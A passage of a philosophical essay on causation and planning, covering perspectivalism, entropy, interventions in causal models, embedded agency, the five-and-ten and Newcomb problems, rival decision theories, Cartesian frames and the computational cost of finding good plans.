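But ignorance of the future cannot be the whole explanation. A grower may not know whether it rained on some night last March, but turning on the heater now cannot make it have rained. *The Practical arrow*, an exchange between Price and Ismael, describes the asymmetry as one of control, in that people think they control some of the future and none of the past. A perspectivalist therefore has to explain why control extends only to the future.

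### A direction from thermodynamics

Thermodynamics offers an explanation. The basic laws are the same in both directions of time, but the events around us are not. Friction turns a puck's motion into heat, but nobody sees the heat in a floor set a puck moving. Physicists describe this as an increase in entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same on a large scale. The usual explanation for the increase is that the universe began with very low entropy, which the laws of motion do not imply.

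The increase in entropy explains why there are records of the past. A foot leaves a print because the sand absorbs its motion as heat and then stays put. The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) that all measurement depends on dissipation of this kind, and that dissipation also gives talk of causes its direction in time. The philosopher David Lewis had studied several asymmetries between past and future and regretted that he could not connect them with entropy, which Rovelli claims to have done.

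If he is right, someone who thinks causal direction is objective can accept Russell's premise and still disagree with Price. The rule that the past stays fixed would come from outside the laws, but its source would be the growth of entropy, which does not require agents.

Perspectivalists can use the same physics. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a "causal agent" as a machine with sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors), a memory and a learning system, powered by a source of useful energy. The actuators do work on the world, and the world does work on the sensors. This difference gives the machine a direction in time, because it can affect only what comes after its actions and sense only what has already happened.

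In Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest example, an agent fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back, while fast ones go over the top. The agent fires both kinds equally often at first. It records each shot and each return, receives a reward for every particle that comes back, and learns to fire mostly slow ones. From the inside, the agent has learned that firing slow particles brings them back. An outside observer who cannot see the records sees only that a powered device now emits less energetic particles and that a target beyond the hill warms more slowly. Milburn and Shrapnel say that causal relations play no role in this outside description. They conclude that causal relations hold between an agent's records of what it did and its records of what it sensed. Sensors alone would not be enough, since a Mars rover's light and temperature readings rise and fall together although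 neither causes the other.

The outside description still includes a causal claim, namely that doing work on the device makes the target warm more slowly. A perspectivalist could reply that whoever supplies the work is another agent, but then there is no longer a contrast between a view with causes and a view without them.

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel use the same machine to answer the charge that perspectivalism makes causation too human. Any agents with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning system should learn nearly the same causal relations, whatever their individual records contain. Evans and colleagues call such a group a perspective and treat agreement within it as a form of objectivity. They also accept that if entropy increased in opposite directions of time in two distant regions of the universe, agents in those regions would disagree about which events were causes and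 which were effects.

This disagreement seems less serious than it sounds. The two agents could agree about every row of the puck table and differ only about which end to hold fixed. An objectivist can say that each is right relative to the direction in which entropy increases nearby, just as "up" depends on the direction of gravity whether or not anyone is there to look up. Evans and colleagues go further and say that the relations an agent learns describe states of its learning system rather than anything in the world. That is harder to accept, because the hill turned back slow particles before the agent had learned anything, and Milburn and Shrapnel themselves say that an agent can learn only if there is reliable structure outside it.

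### Choosing the variables

Even if physics supplied a direction, a causal model would still need variables. The greenhouse model has a variable for whether the heater runs, but none for the temperature of each leaf. Evans and colleagues argue that an agent's body limits which variables it can use. An agent whose only tools were a light source and a light detector would discover only causal relations involving light. Scientific instruments can widen an agent's range, but only if the agent can operate their controls and detect their readings.

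Woodward agrees that causal claims are relative to a choice of system and level of description, but he thinks that once someone has made that choice, whether the variables are causally related is an objective matter. Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, gives much the same answer in a forum discussion. A reader had objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables, and that an AI system might divide it differently from people. Everitt replied that the variables form a frame of reference. Each variable needs a well-defined way to measure, or "get", its value and a well-defined way to "set" it. Once these are in place, the results of an experiment follow the same distribution no matter who runs it.

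In one example from the discussion, two observers use different variables without anyone noticing. A lawn's owner wants the sprinklers to run only when there is a violet cube on the grass, and attaches a sensor to them. The owner then puts out a cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, so the sprinklers stay off and the grass dies. Everitt said that the owner and the sensor measured the cube in different ways, so they were not using the same variable. He accepted that causality depends on the frame and that this could in theory become a problem with a superintelligent system, but he thought the same difficulty affects every use of language to refer to things and is no worse for causality.

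His reply works only if the "set" operation is well defined, which a "get" operation does not guarantee. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is associated with lower risk. Two laboratories could measure the total in the same way and lower it by the same amount, but if one reduced LDL and the other reduced HDL, the effects on heart disease would differ. The probability of heart disease given do(total cholesterol = x) therefore has no single value until someone specifies how to bring the total to x.

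### When an action is a clean intervention

It is rarely obvious which intervention a real action corresponds to. Filling the heater's tank may also spill fuel on the floor, and the fumes may harm the seedlings. A robot has a similar problem at a lower level, because a single motor command does not set any variable relevant to planning. Putting a barrier between two dominoes takes a long series of commands, each adjusted to what the camera shows.

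Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, begins with what an action does to the complete state of the world. Running a policy turns one state into another, and a process that follows turns that state into an outcome. In the paper's main example, a robot rearranges some dominoes, then pushes one and waits for the rest to fall. The variables are the final positions of the dominoes.

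For Cohen, a mechanism is a way of predicting one variable from others that keeps working when the agent does other things. If one domino stands right behind another, the fall of the first predicts the fall of the second, even when the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the line. Predicting the fall of the last domino from the fall of the first is less reliable, because it fails if the robot removes one in between. An action is a clean, or in Cohen's term "surgical", intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism and leaves the rest working. By this test, filling the tank is clean if no fuel spills, or if spilled fuel doesn't affect the seedlings. If fumes from a spill lower survival on heated frosty nights from 0.8 to 0.7, the action has changed the mechanism for Survival as well as the one for Tank. The grower can then either use a funnel to prevent the spill or add the spill to the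 model.

Cohen also says when a model is accurate. Let x be the rule that turns a complete state s into the model's description of it. For every action a and every state s, the model must satisfy

x(the state after doing a in s) = the model's result of applying a to x(s).

Describing the world after an action must give the same result as describing it beforehand and using the model to compute the change. The model's predicted outcome must likewise match the real one. These conditions rule out many choices of variables. Suppose the grower replaced Tank with a variable for whether there is any fuel in the greenhouse. Fuel in the tank and fuel in a can on the shelf would then have the same description, but turning on the switch heats the greenhouse only when the fuel is in the tank, so no mechanism for Heat could give the correct result in both cases.

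An agent therefore cannot divide up the world however it likes. But the test covers only the actions on some list, and Cohen says it is unclear which actions that no agent can perform, such as removing the moon, belong on that list. He suggests that perhaps only physically possible actions matter. He also notes that, strictly speaking, an action changes a mechanism only in the agent's model, because the physical system is not itself divided into variables.

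People also need to decide what counts as an intervention before they see the result. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses an invented dialogue to show what can go wrong otherwise. Omar has data on two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia tells him that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will vary around 0 as it did before. His first attempt leaves B spread over many values, so she tells him to try again. On the second, B is exactly 5, but A is always 1, and she says he must have set A as well. On the third, A behaves as she predicted, and she takes this as confirmation.

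Someone who thought that B causes A could have done the same. Given Omar's data, that model predicts that A will average 2.5 when B is set to 5, so its supporter could dismiss the third attempt for interfering with A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under Sofia's rule, no experiment can refute a model that fits the original observations. They also prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it meets four conditions they consider desirable. They suggest that scientists avoid this circularity by using experimental protocols and background knowledge to limit which actions count as interventions. Everitt's "set" operations can do this too if people specify them in advance.

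The result is a bigger problem for causal models than for facts about plans. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that each action leads to some distribution of outcomes, and ask how to match those actions to interventions in a model. If the grower plans to carry a can to the heater and pour, the seedlings have some probability of surviving, whether or not the pouring counts as do(Tank = 1).

### Where the two sides disagree

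Both sides accept that plans succeed or fail regardless of what anyone wishes. Price argues that the view he developed with Menzies is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, though he thinks its "subjectivity" survives the criticism. The two sides disagree about whether causes would still differ from effects, and whether there would be any definite set of possible interventions, if agents were impossible.

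Ismael (2016), in *How do causes depend on us?*, draws a distinction that narrows the gap on causal direction. A claim can depend on people in two ways. Its truth may depend on who makes it, as with "that man is a foreigner". Or it may be true or false without reference to people, while facts about people explain why they have a concept for it. Light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres would exist without eyes, but only facts about eyes explain why anyone singles out that range. Ismael thinks Price's arguments establish the second kind of dependence. In the puck example, the laws allow both a pattern in which the past stays the same and the future changes, and one in which the future stays the same and the past changes. Both patterns would exist without agents, but the situation of agents explains why people call only one of them causation.

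The argument from physics seems able to show no more than this. The philosopher Jason DeWitt defends a similar position he calls pragmatist realism. On this view, human concerns and practices guide which causes people identify, but the causal relation itself does not depend on an agent's perspective. He argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise, and that Ismael's view is compatible with his own.

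New physics could also affect the argument. Some versions of quantum mechanics include random collapses that run in only one direction of time, and if one of these were correct, the laws would no longer treat past and future alike. Perspectivalism would gain support if someone could coherently describe two agents who live where entropy increases in the same direction but disagree about which events are causes. The model of Evans and colleagues seems to rule out such a disagreement, because it ties the direction of an agent's sensors and actuators to the direction in which entropy increases around it.

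The set of available interventions is a harder problem for the objectivist. Physics may determine which changes are possible, but it does not group them into acts like filling a tank. If learners with very different bodies and senses kept arriving at the same variables, that would suggest the grouping reflects the world more than the learner. If they planned equally well with variables that nobody could translate into one another, the perspectivalist would have the better explanation. Even then, each learner's plans would have definite chances of success, and those chances would be the same for any other learner able to carry out the same physical actions.

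## Planning by an agent that is part of the world

The greenhouse model treats filling the tank as an intervention from outside, but the hand that fills it is part of the same world. Muscles move the hand, a brain directs the muscles, and the brain's state this evening has its own causes.

Suppose the world is deterministic, so that its complete state this morning fixes everything that happens tonight, and suppose the grower is going to fill the tank. The model still assigns the seedlings a 0.55 chance of survival if the tank stays empty. But given this morning's state, the tank can't stay empty, so it is hard to say what fact the 0.55 describes.

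Most theories of rational choice avoid this question by treating the agent as separate from its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent, Alexei, with one that is part of its world, Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Because he is outside the game, he can compare what different presses would do without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and she only ever takes one action. She is too small to hold a complete model of her surroundings, and she is made of the same kind of parts as they are.

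Emmy is an embedded agent, so drawing a causal graph for her is already difficult. As *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* points out, an accurate description of such an agent would be in terms of transistors or neurons, and it is not obvious how to turn that into a graph in which "the action" is a single variable.

### What "could" means if only one thing can happen

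Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains the alternatives by describing a simple planning program. The program starts with an initial state, a goal, a list of actions and a rule for what each action does. It collects the states that it has found a way to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the program has a plan, although it has not yet taken any of the actions.

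On this account, "I could do it" expresses the label "reachable" that a search like this attaches to an option. The search must first label every available action as reachable, since otherwise it would have no options to compare. It then supposes that its output is A and works out what would follow, does the same for B, and returns whichever leads to the better result. All but one of these suppositions are false, but the program can't determine which one is true until it has finished. It also can't skip the comparison and just return the one output it was always going to return.

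So the grower could leave the tank empty, meaning that the grower's deliberation covers that option and would lead to it if the grower ranked it best. It may still be physically impossible that the grower will leave the tank empty, because the impossibility lies in how this grower will rank the options. Yudkowsky made the claim most directly in a comment under the essay, where he said that choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended a related view, that not everything in a deterministic universe need be inevitable. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) examines his argument in detail.

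One commenter replied that we might as well say Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to, which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. This comparison seems to overlook that Mars doesn't predict the results of other orbits, whereas a grower who learns that the fuel is poisonous to seedlings will act differently because the grower's predictions have changed. Another commenter said the whole matter was one of definitions. That objection is harder to answer, since a person who thinks a real choice needs two physically possible outcomes can accept everything in the essay and still refuse to call the result a choice.

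The label identifies which options the search considers. For facts about plans, the bigger gap is that it doesn't explain what makes "if the output were B, Y would follow" correct when the output is in fact A.

A reader of a later online discussion raised a similar problem about Yudkowsky's description of goal-directed agents as funnelling history towards the outcomes they prefer. The reader asked whether, if reality goes only one way, agents narrow down the possibilities an observer has in mind or the ones they have in mind themselves. One reply compared agents to real funnels, which are also part of a deterministic world. Water ends up behind small openings much more often where there is a funnel. The reader concluded that both sets of possibilities are useful, since observers judge how effective an agent is by their own models of what might have happened, while the agent uses its own model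 to select its action.

The observer reads the 0.55 as describing nights like this one except that the tank is empty. We then have to decide how similar those nights must be to this one, including whether the grower's brain must be in the same state. This hardly matters for the seedlings, because the brain affects them only through the hand, but it matters a great deal if something else in the world depends on how the agent decides. Even the simple case can go wrong for an agent that knows its own program.

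### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

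One would expect it to find no such proof. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
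3. The second half is true too, because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. There is therefore a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

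The agent has proved that "if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." This statement is true, but only because the agent won't take the $10, so it doesn't show what the $10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof leads the agent to leave the $10, which makes the statement true.

They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A less biased agent could look for any proof about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better option. In this world it would take the $10, since the correct values are very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world gets harder to predict. If the world's code were complicated enough, the shortest proof would again be spurious.

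Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action a probability of zero, and conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows this with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, cosmic rays cause nearly all the cases in which it takes the $100, and in those cases it loses $900 overall. An agent that relies on these statistics will take the $1, which keeps the statistics accurate.

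An agent could also force itself to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This often works, but an action taken at random may have a different result from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a single random theft, or might overlook it, but would not hire an agent that steals whenever it would benefit.

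Intervening on the agent's output gives the right answer. If we write 10 where the world's code calls for the agent's choice, the agent gets $10. We can do this because we are in Alexei's position. We wrote the problem as a world with a gap for the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant say that making this gap is most of the work. Emmy has to find the gap from inside the world, where she can't simply observe her effect on it.

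### Newcomb's problem and three places to intervene

The five-and-ten world has only one gap, because the agent's choice enters it only once. Other worlds may contain a copy of the agent, or someone who can predict it well. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

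Decision theorists disagree about where in this story to intervene:

- Evidential decision theory does not intervene at all. The planner conditions on the act, treating it as a piece of evidence about the rest of the world.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the physical act, and lets only the effects of the act change with it.
- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, intervenes on the output of the decision procedure. The change then shows up everywhere that someone or something runs the procedure or models it accurately, including in the predictor's head.

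| Rule | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 with one box, 0.01 with both | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | p in either case | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Functional | 0.99 with one box, 0.01 with both | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The $11,000 is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. In the causal row, p is the agent's probability that the box is full. Intervening on the act doesn't change the earlier prediction, so p is the same for both options, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p.

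The causal theorist treats the agent's disposition as a confounder of the act and the prediction, like frost in the greenhouse. The functional theorist agrees that frost is a confounder but doesn't treat the predictor's case the same way, because the predictor's forecast depends on a model of the agent's reasoning, whereas frost doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the grower will decide.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the functional rule combines two separate changes to the causal one. The paper adds a variable to the graph for the agent's policy. Because the predictor responds to the policy, an intervention on the policy changes the prediction by ordinary physical causation. A causal theorist who evaluates policies this way therefore takes only the opaque box.

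The other change is to what counts as a cause, which matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If intervening on my policy means changing only the program in my own machine, the other agent's choice stays the same and I should defect. If it means supposing that our shared code leads to a different choice wherever it runs, the other agent's choice changes with mine and I should cooperate.

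A further case separates choosing a policy from choosing an act. Both of Newcomb's boxes are now transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that one. The verdicts that MacDermott and colleagues derive include these:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, large one full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
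| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, choosing an act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Causal, choosing a policy in advance | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so such agents average about $11,000. An agent that would take only the full box averages $990,010. To get the higher average, the agent has to choose its policy as if it had not yet looked. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

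### What the disagreement does to facts about plans

People who hold these theories can agree on every physical fact about Newcomb's problem, including that the predictor is right 99% of the time, that the opaque box has been full or empty since yesterday, and that no signal travels back in time. They still disagree about what would have happened if an agent who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty had taken only that one. The causal theorist says the agent would have left with nothing, while the functional theorist says the agent would probably have left with a million dollars. P(outcome | do(plan)) therefore has no single value here until someone specifies where in the causal model the intervention is made.

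Such facts can still be objective despite this, because experiments could measure them. MacDermott and colleagues describe one that would measure the effect of the act by finding similar agents in the same situation and assigning their acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Assigning whole policies at random would instead measure the effect of the policy. Whoever ran the experiments, taking both boxes would earn more in the first, and a policy of taking one box would earn more in the second. The remaining dispute is over which result a planner should act on.

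The main defence of the causal answer is that the contents of the box are settled, so taking both pays $1,000 more whatever is in it. Its supporters know that they tend to leave with $1,000 while others leave with a million, but they reply that this proves nothing because the predictor rewards irrationality. One could invent a predictor who rewards any rule, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what someone will decide, not to how they decide it, so the million is open to anyone who predictably takes one box. They concede, however, that they have no formal definition of a fair problem. They also argue that a causal decision theorist with advance warning would want to be bound to take one box, which is an odd thing for the correct theory to recommend. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency.

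The causal rule does worse when the predictor is perfect. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city he is in. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Under the causal rule, he should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee. Yudkowsky and Soares add the option to buy, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping. A causal agent declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, and so acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance of escaping.

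An evidential agent wins the same millions as a functional one, and its rule requires only observed frequencies. But the rule lets other people exploit the agent by arranging what its actions are evidence of. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. She sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't. Once the owner has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents both refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

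### If a program's output had been different

To apply the functional rule, an agent must work out what the world would be like if a certain procedure, given a certain input, had produced a different output. For a deterministic procedure, this is like working out what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. There is no accepted theory of how to do this. We would have to decide which other sums change with this one and which stay the same, and an intervention in a causal model works only if the graph already specifies such dependencies.

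Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of their theory. They assume a graph that shows what depends on the procedure's output, and say it is unclear how to construct one, or even whether Pearl's framework allows it. MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theory "has an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how its followers would find out what they need to know, even in principle. There is no experiment here like the ones for acts and policies. Giving both twins a new program would show what a different program does, not what would follow if the current one had given another answer. Imperfect copies make the problem harder. If a predictor's model of me is only roughly right, what she does should presumably depend less on my choice, but there is no formula for how much less.

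In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This helps only partly, since mathematicians can do it because they don't yet know which one is contradictory, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong because it could prove things about its own choice.

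A better reply is that the causal rule also relies on impossible suppositions. When a causal decision theorist facing a perfect predictor imagines having taken one box and finding it empty, they are imagining that the predictor made a mistake. More generally, a deterministic agent can't perform any act except the one it does perform, so intervening on the act is no more faithful to physics than intervening on the procedure. That seems right, so the functional rule can't be rejected merely because it considers what can't happen. The causal rule still has an advantage, because its user can learn from experiments how the imagined world would go.

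### Taking choice as basic

All of these rules assume that someone has already divided the world into an agent with options and an environment that responds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies this division. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and a state. The frame is therefore a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. The framework assumes that the agent can freely choose any row.

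Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act. The acts available to an agent therefore depend on how finely we describe the world. If we record only the weather and whether the heater ran, leaving the tank empty is the same act as filling it and leaving the switch off, but they are different acts if we also record how much fuel is left. The framework has precise rules for moving between such descriptions and for relating, for example, a company's options to those of its sales department. It can also describe a commitment by treating the later agent, which has fewer options, as part of the earlier one.

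One of their examples is Newcomb's problem, with the contents of the opaque box as the columns:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each column, which is the causal theorist's argument. But the same four outcomes also fit a frame in which the environment settles whether the prediction is right:

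| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is now better in every column. If the prediction has a 99% chance of being right whichever row the agent picks, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Both tables are legitimate frames, so the dispute about where to intervene becomes one about which frame to use, and the definition of a frame does not settle it.

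Frames also take for granted the function that Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent like Emmy lacks. A frame's table gives an outcome for every option, including those the agent will never take. A complete description of a deterministic world contains one course of events and no list of options, so the list has to come from somewhere else. The mathematics also doesn't restrict what can be treated as an agent. We could draw a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt, and it would be as well-formed as the grower's. If the grower chooses and the atmosphere does not, the difference must be in what happens inside the grower.

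## How a physical system can compute a plan, and at what cost

On the simplest account, a grower settles on a plan by searching for a policy that scores well. The search needs a model that predicts what would happen under different actions and a utility function that scores the predicted outcomes. The philosopher John Pollock (2003) shows in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that the model has to include only those background conditions that affect the probability of the outcome, such as the weather in the greenhouse example.

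### Three ways to find the greenhouse plan

As before, a living tray is worth 1. Suppose the fuel for a night's heating costs 0.1. A policy specifies whether to fill the tank, whether to turn on the switch in frost, and whether to turn it on in mild weather. Each choice has two options, so there are eight policies.

Forward search starts in the evening and follows each policy through both kinds of weather. The four policies that leave the tank empty are all worth 0.55. The other four differ:

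| With a full tank | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Heat only in frost | 0.80 |
| Always heat | 0.775 |
| Never heat | 0.55 |
| Heat only on mild nights | 0.525 |

Backward chaining starts from the goal instead. The classic example is STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. According to *Planning and decision theory* (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990), STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, what it makes true and what it may make false. The program picks an action that would achieve the goal and then treats that action's preconditions as new goals. Suppose the goal is a running heater. Turning on the switch will achieve it if the tank is full, so a full tank becomes the new goal. Pouring in fuel will fill the tank if there is fuel in the can, which there is. The plan is therefore to pour in the fuel and then turn on the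 switch. The program never works out what would happen if the tank stayed empty.

STRIPS can only handle a simpler problem than the grower's. In its descriptions, nothing changes unless the planner changes it, so frost can't arrive overnight. A plan either achieves the goal or doesn't, so the program can't weigh the cost of fuel against a slightly better chance that the seedlings survive. When a goal has several parts, STRIPS plans for each part separately and then simulates the combined plan, because a step towards one part may undo another. If the grower also wants the can to stay full, a plan that pours out the fuel fails, and the program has to go back and try another plan.

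Dynamic programming also works backwards from the last decision, but it keeps the probabilities and the scores. With a full tank and frost, heating is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and not heating 0.2, so the grower should heat. On a mild night, heating is worth 0.85 and not heating 0.9, so the grower should not heat. In the evening, a full tank is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8, while an empty one is worth 0.55. The grower can choose between these two totals without reconsidering the night's options.

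Dynamic programming saves little work in a two-step problem but a great deal in a long one. With four possible situations at each of 20 steps, and two actions in each situation, it scores 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 combinations of situation and action. There are more than a million fixed sequences of actions, and far more conditional plans. The method works only if the current situation includes everything about the past that matters for the future, and if the planner can tell which situation it is in.

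### Too many plans to check

With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A computer scoring a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to finish.

The number of conditional plans grows even faster. Suppose a planner chooses between two actions at each of five steps, and makes one of two possible observations between each step and the next. There are 2⁵ = 32 fixed sequences of actions. But a conditional plan must specify one action for the first step, two for the second (one for each possible observation), four for the third (one for each possible history of observations), and so on. That is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are 2³¹ conditional plans, or more than two billion. With ten steps, the number of conditional plans has 308 digits.

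Each of these plans has a definite chance of success, and at least one has the highest chance. A planner could know every mechanism in the model and still never find out which plan that is.

Dynamic programming can find the best policy without listing every candidate, so a large number of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how quickly the work grows as the description of the problem gets longer. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the description's length. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is equally hard when the planner can only partly observe its situation.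 If the planner can observe its situation fully and the description lists every situation, the time needed grows only polynomially. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

These results concern worst cases. If that belief is correct, no method is fast on every planning problem. But the problems people meet in practice may still be easy, and a good plan may be easy to find even when the best one is not. Pollock's *Against Optimality* gives an example whose numbers make it look hopeless. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each push costs $2, and each removed block earns $100. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 chances to push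 a button, and between pushes can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

The player's knowledge could be in any of more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states. Yet people quickly see that they should push each button once and never pay to look. Pushing the button for an untried block earns $53 on average, but a block that is still there after a push must be greasy, so trying it again earns only $8. Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time and found that none could solve the problem. People can, he argues, partly because they need to consider only the states their plan might lead to.

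Predicting the results of even one plan can take a lot of computation, because any action has endless consequences. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock points out that feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier. A planner can normally ignore this, but not if the cat is balanced on a board that will collapse under any extra weight. Which consequences are worth computing depends on the plan and the circumstances, so a planner can't prepare a complete list beforehand. People also save effort by leaving their plans vague. For example, someone who plans to walk to the kitchen doesn't decide in advance where to put each foot.

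### Whether there is a best plan

Pollock also argues that outside small, artificial problems there may be no best plan. He agrees that agents should choose whole plans rather than single actions. For example, someone with a one-ton truck may do best by carrying a ton of gold on one trip and a ton of silver on another. If they compared only single trips, they might carry both loads at once and risk damaging the truck's springs. But he denies that a planner can choose between plans simply by comparing their expected values.

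Pollock's example is an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, delivering it to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is then worth 13, more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the office 2 plan can make that plan better again. If a planner may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it will never adopt anything. Pollock argues that forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands would not help, because the plan to make two trips with the truck also combines unrelated errands.

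The difficulty disappears if every candidate covers the same decisions. Each of the eight greenhouse policies specifies only what to do about the tank and the switch, so nobody can make one look better by adding an errand. Since there are finitely many policies, at least one must be unbeaten.

Pollock accepts this for small, closed problems, such as those of a mail-delivery robot. He thinks it fails for an agent like a planetary rover, which keeps discovering new dangers and opportunities. To cover everything, the rover would have to compare "universal plans", which say what to do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Even if it could recognise only 300 yes-or-no properties, it would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By the estimate Pollock uses, the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. A narrower scope is manageable, but the answer depends on what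 the planner left out. If the grower's house uses the same fuel as the greenhouse, the best policy for the greenhouse alone may not be part of the best policy for both.

Both sides seem to be right. Once someone has fixed a finite set of decisions, there is a fact about which policy scores highest, but Pollock's argument is a reason to doubt that agents in a complicated world could aim to find that policy.

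His alternative is for the agent to keep improving a "master plan", which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan and C is a possible change to it, the value of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after the change) − EV(M),

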